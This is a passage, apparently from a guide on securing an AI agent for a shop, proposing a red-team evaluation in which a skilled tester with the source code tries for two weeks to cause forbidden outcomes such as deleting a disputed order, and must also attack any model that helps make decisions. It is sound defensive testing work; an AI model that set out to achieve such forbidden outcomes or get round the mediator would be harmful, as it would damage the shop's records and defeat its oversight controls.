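The shop should write down perhaps ten outcomes that must never happen, such as the deletion of a disputed order. It should then give a skilled tester the source code, the rules and two weeks to cause as many of them as possible, and let the tester see every refusal. The result is the number of forbidden outcomes the tester achieved. Zero would be encouraging, though another tester, or the same one with a third week, might still achieve one.

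The tester can again send requests straight to the mediator. But where a model helps make the decision, as with the second reviewer or automatically drafted rules, the tester has to attack that model too.

When the shop replaces the agent's model, it should measure attack success, refusals, completed tasks and delay again. It needs to repeat the 12-order test after any change to the mediator, the view or the database, but not after a change of model, because the mediator's decision on each order doesn't depend on the model.
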